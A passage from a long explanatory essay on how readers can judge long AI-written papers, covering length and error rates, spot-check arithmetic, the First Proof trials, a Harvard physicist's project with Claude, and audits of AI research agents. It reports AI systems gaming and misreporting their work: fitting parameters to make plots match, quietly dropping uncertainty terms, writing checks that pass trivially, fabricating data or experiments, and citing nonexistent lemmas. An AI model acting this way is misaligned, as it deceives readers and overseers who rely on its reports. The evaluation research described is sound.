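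In the formula, n is the number of tokens, and k is the number of key tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world. Key tokens have error rate e_key, and the rest have a much lower rate, e_non. Arbuzov and colleagues cite measurements that put key tokens at 5 to 10% of a text. They assume that k grows more slowly than n, so doubling the length falls well short of doubling the risk. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates on a single benchmark. The formula explains how a long text can be reliable, but it can't be used to calculate a probability for any particular paper.

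### Whether longer AI text is less accurate

So far we have assumed that q stays the same as the paper grows. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of assumption in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words, split each biography into single facts, and used an automated method to check each fact against Wikipedia and Google. The share of facts with support, known as factual precision, fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500, so the error rate rose from 5.5% to 9.5%. If both lengths have the same number of facts per word, a 500-word biography contains between eight and nine times as many errors as a 100-word one. In descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell less, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

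To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues tested whether early mistakes lead to later ones. They had GPT-4o continue biographies from a first sentence that they had made false. The precision of the second sentence dropped by only half a point, and the rest of the biography was no worse. The number of words on another topic that came first also made little difference. But precision was two to three points higher when the model divided 400 words between two parts of a person's life than when it wrote all 400 about one. They attribute this to "facts exhaustion", in which a model first uses the facts it has learned best and then fills the remaining space with less certain details.

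These figures are for lists of remembered facts, so they don't apply directly to a proof or an experiment. But if a user asks for forty pages about an idea that needs only ten, the model might similarly add comparisons and extensions that it has less basis for, though few of these would be key steps.

Tests on newer models give mixed results. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks whose long answers a program can check item by item. One task was to replace each letter of a DNA sequence with the letter it pairs with. Across the tasks, models were more accurate early in an answer than late. Errors also clustered strongly. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right.

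The scoring may account for part of this because it compares answers position by position, so one skipped letter can put all the later ones out of line. The researchers therefore altered earlier letters in the DNA answers and found that adding errors did make the model more likely to get a later letter wrong. Length had a separate effect, but 95% of it had appeared by about the 67th item.

Zhao and colleagues' results may not conflict with those of Amit and colleagues, because the first team falsified one sentence of a biography and the second altered items throughout a repetitive sequence. A proof differs from both kinds of text, and its steps depend on one another far more than the facts in a biography do. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports no systematic rise in false claims towards the end of AI responses, but it has little data on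 responses with more than a dozen claims.

Longer answers can come from better models. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on legal questions, the models that wrote more tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. The higher scores probably reflect ability rather than length, since GPT-5.5 came second with one of the shortest answers, at about 990 words.

Length alone gives an outsider no good reason to distrust a paper, but it makes the paper harder to check. The experts' reference answers in *Legal Research Bench* averaged 536 words, while the wordiest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote about 2,320. Much of the extra text was headings, background and careful treatment of undisputed points. If the substance fits in 536 words, a reader who picks passages at random from the long version will find it less than a quarter of the time.

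### What a spot check can find

Suppose an outsider picks m of a paper's N claims at random and checks only those. If k of the N claims are faulty, the chance of picking at least one faulty claim is

P = 1 − C(N − k, m) / C(N, m)

There are C(N, m) ways to choose m claims out of N. If k of the N claims are faulty, C(N − k, m) of those choices miss every fault. With 200 claims, three faults and 20 random checks, the chance of finding at least one fault is about 27%.

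The reader also has to recognise the fault. If they do so only one time in five, the chance of finding at least one of the three faults falls to about 6%. The table extends this invented example to longer checks. Its last column is for a reader who needs to find one particular fault, such as the only one in a key step.

| Claims checked, out of 200 | Picks at least one of three faults | Recognises at least one | Recognises one particular fault |
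|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27% | 6% | 2% |
| 50 | 58% | 14% | 5% |
| 100 | 88% | 27% | 10% |
| 200 | 100% | 49% | 20% |

Even someone who checks every claim has slightly less than an even chance of finding any fault at all.

Length is the biggest problem when a single fault decides whether the paper is right. Suppose the paper doubles from 200 claims to 400, and the number of faulty claims also doubles, from three to six. Twenty random checks still have a 27% chance of picking at least one faulty claim. But if only one key step is wrong, the chance of picking it falls from 10% to 5%.

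The one-in-five figure is an assumption, but people do miss most errors in long texts. For *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted 1,000 contradictions in 200 AI-written stories and asked two professional novelists to find them. The novelists found 14% or 17% (the paper gives both figures), while an automated checker found 55%. The novelists were paid a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days, so they can't have spent long on each one.

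Reviewers of scientific papers do somewhat better. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers added nine major errors to each of three medical papers and sent them to reviewers for the BMJ, a leading medical journal. More than 400 reviewers read each paper, and they found an average of 2.6 to 3 of the nine errors.

Specialists usually know which step is hardest, and they use that to choose what to check. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 95 people who edit or publish mathematics journals, and many said that referees skip the steps they could fill in themselves. One interviewee opens even a 70-page paper at page 37, because "this is where the action has to be". Referees also become suspicious when a theorem seems too strong for the methods used to prove it, or when the write-up suddenly becomes less detailed.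 An outsider might also notice the missing detail, but couldn't tell whether leaving it out was routine.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a specialist reads only ten steps. These include the faulty key step 80% of the time, and the specialist recognises the fault in 80% of those cases. The specialist therefore finds the fault 64% of the time, while an outsider who checks twice as many claims at random finds it 2% of the time.

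This way of reading can miss a mistake in a step that seems plausible. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, thought it excellent, and "simply believed the second part".

### Length and the ability to spot an error

The length of a text may affect how likely readers are to notice an error. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* with 24 professionals from fields such as finance, healthcare and technology. Each participant read 15 GPT-5 responses to questions from a standard test of critical thinking, such as whether a statement relies on a certain assumption. Each response gave some reasoning and then a yes-or-no conclusion, and participants judged whether the response was correct. Eight responses were correct, and in the other seven the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning.

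The responses ran from 42 to 150 words. The researchers divided them into three groups by length and estimated how often people judged each kind correctly. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Length of response | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 71% (53–85%) | 25% (13–42%) |
| Medium | 81% (72–88%) | 54% (36–71%) |
| Long | 80% (54–93%) | 31% (17–49%) |

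People accepted most of the correct responses at every length but were much worse at rejecting wrong ones. They rejected wrong responses most often when these were of medium length, and even then did little better than chance.

By these estimates, participants accepted 80% of the correct long responses and 69% of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio for a reader's approval is therefore about 1.15, almost the same as in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment. The ratio is about 1.8 for medium responses and slightly below one for short ones.

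The advantage of medium length may not be real. With seven wrong responses split into three groups, each group has only two or three, so a couple of unusually easy questions could have produced the advantage. The intervals for medium and long responses also overlap. The researchers did not write the same response at several lengths, so some other difference between the responses may explain the result, and they did not control reading time. Even the "long" responses were only about the length of one paragraph in a technical paper. The experiment is better evidence that people miss errors in short texts than that they miss more errors in long ones.

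A study of AI tutoring offers similarly uncertain evidence that longer replies are harder to understand. In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), each extra 100 words in the AI's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn. This may be because students who were already more confused received longer replies. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding even after the analysis controlled for length, so cutting a text won't necessarily make it clearer.

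### Which faults of coherence an outsider can find

The wrong responses in the experiment by Friedman and colleagues had conclusions that contradicted their own reasoning. Participants could see this without specialist knowledge, and some commented on a switch at the end. These are the errors that non-experts have the best chance of finding in a technical paper, because they only need to compare one part of the text with another.

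Here is an invented paper, cut down to a few lines:

> **Abstract.** In a study of 812 cancer patients, screening raised average survival from 4.1 to 6.3 years.
>
> **2. Methods.** Let s be a patient's survival, measured from diagnosis to death. We compare patients diagnosed through screening with patients diagnosed after symptoms appeared. Section 5 gives separate results for smokers.
>
> **3. Results.** Among the 821 patients, average s was 6.3 years with screening and 4.1 years without. Since s = 0.4, screening reached fewer than half of the patients.
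>
> **4. Conclusion.** Screening lengthens patients' lives by 2.2 years.

An outsider can find these inconsistencies without knowing anything about cancer. The number of patients changes from 812 to 821. The symbol s first means a length of time and later a share of patients. The paper refers to results for smokers in Section 5 but ends with Section 4.

Inconsistencies would be harder to find in a full paper, where the conflicting statements may be far apart. In the AI-written stories that Li and colleagues studied, contradictions about dates and places were separated by about 30% of the story on average, which would be twelve pages in a forty-page paper. But a reader can search the document for each number in the abstract, note what each symbol means when it first appears, and list the promises made in the introduction, instead of checking passages at random.

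Now suppose the author corrects the patient count, uses a different symbol for the share, and adds the results for smokers. The paper is then coherent, but its conclusion may still be false.

A hypothetical patient has a tumour that a scan could detect at age 60. It causes symptoms at 62.2 and kills the patient at 66.3. Without screening, doctors diagnose the cancer when symptoms appear, and the patient survives for another 4.1 years. With screening, they diagnose it at 60, and the patient survives for another 6.3 years but still dies at 66.3. If every patient were like this one, all the figures in the paper could be accurate even though screening had lengthened nobody's life.

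Epidemiologists call this lead-time bias. They avoid it by comparing death rates between whole groups of people with and without access to screening, instead of counting years from diagnosis. An outsider will not find the problem by comparing parts of the paper, because survival has the same definition throughout. That definition is sensible for other purposes, such as telling patients how long people usually live after a diagnosis. To see the problem, a reader has to know what the measure is for and how it can mislead. Some outsiders would work this out in such a short example, but they are less likely to do so in a forty-page paper from an unfamiliar field.

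A mathematical definition can fail in the same way, by being so strict that no object satisfies it. Every theorem about such objects is then true, and its proof may be valid, but the theorem applies to nothing.

AI-written papers may be especially likely to be coherent but wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that once a model gets a key token wrong, the text that follows tends to agree with the mistake. Strong models also rarely contradict themselves. In tests by Li and colleagues, an automated checker found about one contradiction per 88,000 words of fiction by GPT-5, although the checker misses many. If technical papers are similar, most will pass a coherence check whether or not their conclusions are true.

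### What a contradiction proves

If two statements in a paper contradict each other, at least one of them is false. An outsider who finds a contradiction has therefore found an error, provided they understood both statements. But they may have misread statements that are consistent. For example, the larger of two patient counts might include nine people whom the analysis left out, and mathematicians often reuse a symbol after announcing its new meaning.

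A contradiction alone doesn't show which statement is wrong, but an outsider can sometimes work out whether it affects the conclusion. In the invented paper, the gain of 2.2 years is 6.3 minus 4.1. The number of patients isn't used in that calculation, so the discrepancy between 812 and 821 doesn't change the result, though it might matter to someone asking how precise the result is. If the abstract gave 6.3 years and the results gave 5.3, the reader couldn't tell whether the gain was 2.2 years or 1.2, and someone would have to check the data.

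A small mistake is weak evidence about the rest of a paper, because sound papers contain small mistakes too. The strength of that evidence depends on how errors cluster across papers. In the earlier hypothetical example, where one paper in five has ten errors and the others have none, a reader who finds one error can be sure the paper has nine more.

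## What specialists find when they check AI-written proofs and theory

A paper without contradictions can still fail at a key step, and it usually takes a specialist to notice. First Proof, the project behind the controlled trial that Tao describes, has an unusually full record of specialists checking AI-written work. Its organisers publish the problems, the AI solutions and the referees' reports, so anyone can see which solutions failed and where.

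The First Proof project began in February 2026, when eleven mathematicians posted ten problems from their own research and held back the solutions for about a week. Anyone could try the problems with any AI system. *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) reports that AI systems wrote confident proofs for all ten problems in the organisers' own tests, two of which were correct. Other people's attempts did better, and together the AI systems solved at least six problems. But nobody graded the attempts formally, and *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* (Moskowitz) reports that the organisers found some of them nearly impossible to vet.

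*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the next trial, which the organisers ran themselves. Mathematicians contributed ten problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages, and four AI systems had 24 hours to solve them without human help. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The others were harnesses, programs that call a chatbot's model many times and have its work checked and revised. The systems produced 39 solutions, because a technical fault left one of them without an answer to one problem. The organisers gave the solutions animal names to hide which system had written each one, and 30 specialists met at Harvard on June 4 and 5 to referee them.

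Two or three referees graded each solution. "Essentially flawless" meant they had only stylistic complaints. "Minor revisions" allowed errors that a mathematician in the field could fix so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction. "Major revisions" meant a flaw that would take significant work to repair, and "reject" meant the whole strategy might be beyond saving. A correct and comprehensible solution had to get at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or references. The editors then settled on one grade per solution and counted the top two grades as passes.

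| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution, but only 17 of the 39 solutions (44%) passed. The pass rate was 55% for the three systems other than Momus, whose developers say that technical faults corrupted some of its runs.

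Anyone could have spotted some of the failures, because at least five of the rejected solutions contained an admission that they were incomplete, although one was then written as if the proof were complete. An outsider who set those five aside would have been left with 34 solutions, of which exactly half passed.

### Detail where the argument is easy

The referees noticed that in many solutions the routine parts were meticulous, while the hardest steps got little attention. Some solutions justified a key step by appealing to unstated "standard arguments" or by citing a paper that does not contain the result.

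The third problem is a good example because its easy half needs only school mathematics. It concerns a set of coins that each land heads with probability p and have weights that add up to one. If you toss them all, the weights of the coins that land heads add up to p on average. The problem is to find the values of p for which the chance that this total is at least p is always at least p, whatever the weights.

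It isn't for p = 0.6 or p = 0.4. With two coins that each weigh one half, the total reaches 0.6 only if both land heads, which has a probability of 0.36. With three coins of equal weight, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two land heads, which has a probability of about 0.35. The same two sets of coins rule out every value between one third and one, except one half.

The hard half is showing that the inequality holds for smaller values of p. The mathematicians who set the problem had linked it to a conjecture that is almost 40 years old, and a partial result on that conjecture let them prove the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspected that extending the proof to p = one third would be about as hard as settling the conjecture.

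The solutions from UCLA's harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both failed. UCLA's harness handled the easy half correctly, but for the hard half it relied on two lemmas that it attributed to earlier papers. ChatGPT used two similar lemmas to cover every p up to one third. The referees could not find any of these lemmas in the cited sources. They constructed a counterexample to one of UCLA's lemmas and pointed out that a slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's is a form of another open conjecture.

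ProofCouncil's solution passed, although it proved less. It established the inequality for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for 2/6, 2/7, 2/8 and so on, a second family that the referees thought was new. A reader who could not check the lemmas would probably have preferred a paper with a complete answer, but a specialist who knew the old conjecture would have distrusted such an answer immediately, as Greiffenhagen's interviewees do when a theorem seems too strong for its methods.

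ChatGPT's solution to the fourth problem relied on a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the statement it had to prove. The solution credited this theorem to Proposition 9.1 of a paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who had set the problem, and deduced the rest trivially. Guth's paper contains no such theorem. A non-expert could have looked up Proposition 9.1 and seen a different statement, but might not have known whether the two were equivalent.

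A claim may be true even if the sources cited for it don't prove it. In the eighth problem, ProofCouncil relied on a "fact" and cited two sources for it, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true, spent a lot of time looking for a proof, and concluded that one would take substantial work. ChatGPT's solution to the same problem was clear on the easy material, but at the crucial step it gave a vague paragraph citing books and papers that are important in the field but unrelated to the claim.

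A proof with missing citations can still be correct. Three solutions to the second problem followed a recent paper closely, and two of them didn't cite it at all. One borrowed its terminology and even its labels, and the referees thought a journal would probably have rejected a human author immediately for this. All three proofs were correct apart from small faults. Poor attribution is evidence of how the author works, but an outsider can't conclude much from it about whether the theorem is true.

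### The difference one word can make

ChatGPT's solution to the fifth problem contained an error that Abouzaid and colleagues said "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate". The problem concerns a curve, fixed at both ends, that random noise keeps disturbing and that gets an extra push wherever its height is zero. An invariant distribution assigns probabilities to the curve's possible shapes, and the motion leaves those probabilities unchanged. The task was to prove or disprove that the curve has at most one invariant distribution.

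ChatGPT correctly constructed one invariant distribution, μ. To rule out a second, it used a property called absolute continuity. Roughly, this means that if μ gives a set of shapes probability zero, then a curve also has probability zero of being in that set later, whatever shape it starts from. If this holds, μ is the only invariant distribution.

But the result that ChatGPT cited establishes the property only for *almost* every starting shape. In probability theory, "almost every" allows exceptions whose total probability under μ is zero. A second invariant distribution could be concentrated entirely on those exceptions, and the cited result would not rule it out. The solution had identified this property as the "key point", so even an outsider could have known where to look, but they would also have had to notice that the word "almost" was missing and understand why it mattered.

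ProofCouncil also used absolute continuity to solve this problem, but it proved the estimate it needed in a lemma of its own. All three referees graded the solution essentially flawless. The approach was new, and one intermediate result was stronger than its counterpart in the human proof, which had taken a group of specialists four to five weeks. An outsider would have seen two dense papers, each claiming a full proof based on absolute continuity.

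The quality of the writing would not have helped an outsider much in judging the proofs. UCLA's solution to the seventh problem was correct, but it used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. ProofCouncil's solution to the first problem was also correct, except for a summary of the strategy that one referee called "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description". The technical argument did not depend on this summary, but an outsider might have read the summary and skipped the argument.

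Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Nature that the problems no system solved tended to be further from anything already in the literature. They may not have been the hardest ones for people. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) also quotes Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team, who said that the systems sometimes lacked one "critical and unexpected idea" needed to close the last gap. If errors cluster in this way, a specialist can use the distance from known results to decide how suspicious to be, but an outsider usually can't measure that distance.

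### How far specialists agree

*First Proof Second Batch* shows the individual recommendations in a chart, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) transcribes them. For 38 of the 39 solutions, all the referees agreed on whether the solution passed or failed. The exception was UCLA's solution with the undefined word, for which one of three referees recommended major revisions. The referees of that solution complained mostly about the writing.

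The referees agreed less about small faults. In 8 of the 17 solutions that passed, at least one referee flagged a mathematical error or gap while another found nothing wrong with the mathematics. Of the three referees who judged ChatGPT's solution to the seventh problem, one thought it flawless, one wanted better citations, and one wanted a mathematical correction.

The agreement on passes and fails is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The solutions were at most 12 pages long, a human solution existed for comparison, and the referees were in the same building and could ask each other mathematical questions. A journal referee who receives a forty-page paper on an open problem usually has none of these advantages.

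Some of the papers Gans sent to economics journals during his year of AI-first research overclaimed their equilibria, the outcomes in which nobody would gain by acting differently, and usually only one referee noticed. An outsider who asks just one knowledgeable friend may therefore not hear about such a fault. If each specialist independently has an even chance of noticing a fault, one specialist will miss it half the time, while three will all miss it only one time in eight. Specialists with the same training may overlook the same things, so the real benefit of asking three is probably smaller.

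### The time it takes

Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that refereeing a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more. First Proof cut this to two days by bringing the referees together and giving them research funding. Even so, Williams called grading the AI solutions "painful, thankless". Some correct solutions were so strange or clunky that they took hours to decipher. ProofCouncil's solution to the tenth problem took the right approach, but its computations were confusing and unjustified, and one referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair it.

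ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote its ten solutions in about six hours for $117. The referees made roughly 100 recommendations on the 39 solutions, or about two and a half for each. In October 2026, OpenAI posted results on 372 problems, which at that rate would call for more than 900 recommendations. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to withdraw or repair some of those results within days.

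Developers who can't get specialists have to grade in some other way. *Continual Graph Memory* describes a system called Ansatz that, by its developers' criteria, fully solved nine of the ten June problems and partly solved the coin problem. A verification program reviewed its steps as it worked, and separate grading sessions then compared its conclusions with the published answers. This comparison helps with the coin problem, where the solver has to discover the answer. It helps very little when a problem asks for a proof of a given statement, because every attempt, good or bad, ends with that statement.

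### A physics paper that looked finished after three days

In December 2025 Matthew Schwartz, a professor of physics at Harvard, supervised Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation, which he later described on Anthropic's website. When electrons and positrons collide at high energy, they produce a spray of particles, and a number called the C-parameter describes its shape. Physicists can predict how often each value should occur, except near a kink in the distribution known as the Sudakov shoulder, where the usual approximations give nonsensical results. The project was to correct the prediction there.

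Schwartz chose this problem because he was confident he could solve it himself and so could check every step. He first asked the leading models for the whole paper in a single prompt, and all of them failed. He then gave Claude written instructions and let it do all the calculating, programming and writing, without editing any files himself.

After three days, Claude had completed 65 of 102 planned tasks and produced a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft looked professional, and the theoretical curves agreed with a simulation. Schwartz then read it closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors that made them differ.

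A later plot was worse. Schwartz had asked for an uncertainty band, which shows how far a prediction moves when physicists vary certain choices in the calculation. Claude left out one of the three kinds of variation on the grounds that it was too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The result looked exactly as a physicist would hope. By then Claude no longer reported any errors when asked to look for them, and Schwartz realised that he would have to check everything himself.

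The most serious error was at the beginning of the paper, in its factorization formula. Such a formula splits a difficult prediction into simpler factors that physicists can calculate separately, such as one for the narrow jets of particles and one for the low-energy radiation between them. Claude had taken the formula from a different physical system without adapting it, and all the later results depended on it. Schwartz, who has worked in this field for decades, missed the problem at first because the formula looked natural.

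Schwartz needed hours to confirm that the error was in Claude's treatment of the jets, but the fix was short. He told Claude that the treatment was wrong and that it needed to derive a new factor from first principles. Claude did so, corrected the formula and recalculated what followed.

He then took Claude through the standard checks in his field. One is that a prediction must not depend on an arbitrary energy scale that physicists introduce along the way. Another is that a calculation of this type, when expanded step by step, must reproduce known simpler results. Each check exposed mistakes in the equations or the code. Claude could carry out a check in about five minutes once Schwartz had named it, but it had not identified which checks to do. He also had GPT and Gemini review the calculations, and in a few cases all three models missed the same terms.

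Some of Claude's own checks would have passed even if the result were wrong. In one, it had simplified a formula so far that the two sides would agree whatever the physics. An outsider who read that the result had been "verified" would have had no reason to doubt it.

The finished paper came out on January 5, 2026, after about two weeks and more than 110 drafts. Schwartz considers it a valuable contribution with a new factorization theorem, and says other physicists are using it. He estimates the work would have taken him three to five months alone. The final plot looks similar to the faked one, so nobody could have told which was right by looking at them.

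This is one physicist's account of his own paper, and Claude Opus 4.5 is now a year old. Still, the central error has something in common with several in First Proof. Momus applied a theorem about paper Möbius bands, which bend without stretching, to maps that do stretch. ChatGPT treated a result about almost every starting shape as if it held for every one. All three errors came from applying an established result where its conditions weren't met, which looked natural to anyone who didn't know the conditions.

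### When the specialist's answer is wrong

By October 2026 the leading systems had improved considerably. In First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), about 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The ten new problems had human proofs of up to 12 pages. Wrong answers now lost points, so a system could do better by not answering. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, got nine right, while GPT-6 Astra alone got seven right for $36. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system.

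The other three systems did much worse. MerLean, also built on GPT models, got four right. Humanize, which uses a model that anyone can download, got none. Anthropic's Siege submitted only five answers and got three right, so its answers were right more often than its score suggests. The chance that a solution was right ranged from zero to 90%, depending on the system. Few things an outsider could see in the text would be as informative as knowing which system wrote it.

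Correct answers were not always well written. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative scores for exposition. The referees judged the citations adequate in seven of its ten solutions but only four of GPT-6 Astra's.

Specialists' own solutions can need work too. Before the June trial, First Proof's organisers had a referee check every human solution for clarity and correctness, and some authors revised theirs as a result.

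If a model is right nearly every time, a disagreement with a specialist is weaker evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model answers well-defined research questions, that specialists' reference solutions are right 95% of the time, that the model's errors are independent of theirs, and that the two never give the same wrong answer. The table shows which is likely to be right when the model and the reference disagree.

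| How often the model is right overall | Model is right | Reference is right | Neither is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 98% | 71% | 28% | 1% |

If a model is right half the time, a mismatch between its answer and the reference solution almost always means the model made a mistake. If it is right 98% of the time, the mistake is more likely to be in the reference solution, even though the specialist is very reliable. So the specialist can't simply mark the answer wrong, and an outsider shouldn't take the mismatch as proof that the model failed.

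The 98% in this example applies to single answers. A paper's conclusion may depend on many such answers, and its author also has to set up the calculations, which Claude did incorrectly for the factorization formula. On First Proof, which required complete proofs, GPT-6 Astra got seven out of ten right, but ten problems are too few to give a precise rate.

Specialists can still settle many of these disagreements by finding the step that fails. The referees who rejected UCLA's answer to the coin problem had an explicit counterexample to one of its lemmas, which other mathematicians can check. An outsider who hears that a specialist has rejected an AI-written paper can ask whether the specialist found an error that others can check or only reached a different answer.

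## Papers that report experiments: faults that do not show in the text

The First Proof referees could judge a proof from its text and their own knowledge, because a proof's correctness does not depend on what the author did before writing it down. A paper that reports an experiment describes work that its readers did not witness. If the author writes that a program ran ten times when it ran nine times, even the best specialist in the field cannot tell from the text.

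### From the data to the sentence

Suppose a paper reports that a new program classified 90% of 1,000 photographs of moles correctly, compared with 88% for the best earlier program. Researchers usually get such a number in three stages, and something can go wrong at each. They train the program on one part of their data (the training set), compare versions of it on a second part (the validation set), and measure the final version once on a third part that they have kept back (the test set).

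The photographs may not exist, or the researchers may have used only the 200 that were quickest to process. If pictures of the same patient are in both the training set and the test set, the program may recognise the patient instead of the disease. This form of data leakage makes the program seem to perform better than it would in a clinic. The code may also differ from the method in the paper, for instance because someone switched off the component that gives the method its name.

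To see how selective reporting can mislead, suppose the researchers trained 20 versions of the program, none of them really better than the old one, and reported only the version with the highest test score. With 1,000 photographs, luck typically moves a score of 88% up or down by about one percentage point. If each version's luck were independent, the best of the 20 would score almost 90% on average. Luck could then explain the whole improvement, and a reader who is told about only one version couldn't know this.

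Finally, someone may make a mistake when putting the result into a table and describing it. They may copy the 90% from a run with different settings, or write that the program succeeds because it examines the edge of the mole, which nobody tested. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) calls an unresolved mismatch between a claim and the evidence given for it "claim drift". A change of plan halfway through is not drift if the method description and the conclusion change with it.

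### Two research agents under test

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for faults of this kind in two programs that carry out machine-learning research and write it up, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The Carnegie Mellon University team invented a task that could not have been in the underlying models' training data. Each item was a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol", determined whether the right answer was "accept" or "reject".

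To look for leakage, the researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test items the wrong label. A program that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%, so a higher score would suggest that the program had seen the test answers. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in five of 20 runs and reported 100% in three of those.

The code pointed to a different cause. The system had often replaced the supplied data with a small part of it, or with data it had made up, and had not looked at the test answers. The papers did not always mention the replacement. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it. The researchers knew that 100% was impossible because they had corrupted the labels themselves, but a reader who did not know this would have seen an excellent result.

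The researchers also tested for selective reporting. Both systems score their own experiments to decide which to take further, and the scoring program has access to the test results. The researchers took sets of five experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the change, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. A test score that has influenced the choice of experiment is no longer a fair measurement, for the same reason as in the example of the 20 versions.

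Some choices were arbitrary rather than self-serving. When Agent Laboratory had to pick four datasets from a list of 20, it took the first four in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. It also tended to use whichever accuracy measure came first in the instructions.

Luo and colleagues then measured how well an auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four faults. They gave it instructions on how to recognise each one. For each fault, it examined 200 research projects, half of which had the fault. Where a fault was rare or absent, the researchers planted it, for example by changing the code so that the training data included the test set. The table shows how often the auditor was right. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

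| Fault | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data leaking into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading choice of measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor reported a fault in 47% of the projects that had it and in 44% of those that didn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so a reader who thought the fault was 50% likely should raise that estimate to about 51% after a warning. With the logs and code, the figures were 78% and 30%, and the same reader should raise the estimate to about 72%.

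The design of the test may partly explain the result for leakage. The researchers describe planting that fault in the code and the logs, and if they did not change the papers, no one could have found it by reading a paper alone. The test still fairly represents the problem readers face, though. A stronger auditor than Gemini 2.5 Flash would probably make better use of the records and raise fewer false alarms, but it could not recover information that a paper leaves out.

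### Comparing generated papers with their own records

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues at the University of Tokyo, in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), describe a system that takes a published paper and its code, tries to improve on the method, and writes up the result. They had it write six papers on each of three published works, then picked the best paper from each set and compared its text with the code and results.

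None of the three papers cited a nonexistent work or used a method that leaked test data. The method descriptions were mostly accurate, although one included a procedure that was optional in the code and never ran. All three papers had irrelevant citations, and some drew conclusions from figures that didn't support them. At least two described extra experiments that never took place, even though the instructions forbade this. These were in side analyses, not the main results, and Miyai and colleagues think human reviewers might miss them too.

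The researchers also saw how such inventions can arise. During development, an AI reviewer criticised a draft for having too few ablation studies, which are experiments that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters. The writing program then invented some, and the review score went up. Telling it not to invent data did not solve the problem. It helped more to give the program a well-organised summary of the real results, so that it had something true to write. Some papers the researchers did not choose had higher review scores than the ones they chose, but contained more invented numbers and claims.

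One fault was in the code. The task was to separate images of familiar kinds of object from images of unfamiliar kinds. By convention, programs in this field load the two groups separately, so every batch contains only one group. The system's code adjusted each score using statistics from its batch, and those statistics depended on which group the batch came from. The measured performance improved for a reason that would disappear in real use, where the images arrive mixed. Miyai and colleagues say that an expert would recognise the mistake immediately, but the expert would need to see the code, or at least a sentence in the paper about adjusting scores by batch.

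These three papers came from a system built on a 2025 model, and the system's own developers checked them. The developers had every file and knew the published methods well. Few readers of a paper would have the same access and knowledge.

### Stronger agents and the same kinds of fault

Newer agents have improved unevenly. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for 15 follow-up studies that nobody had yet published. Nine agents attempted all 15 with no time limit. A grading program built on GPT-6 Astra then compared each paper with its code and logs.

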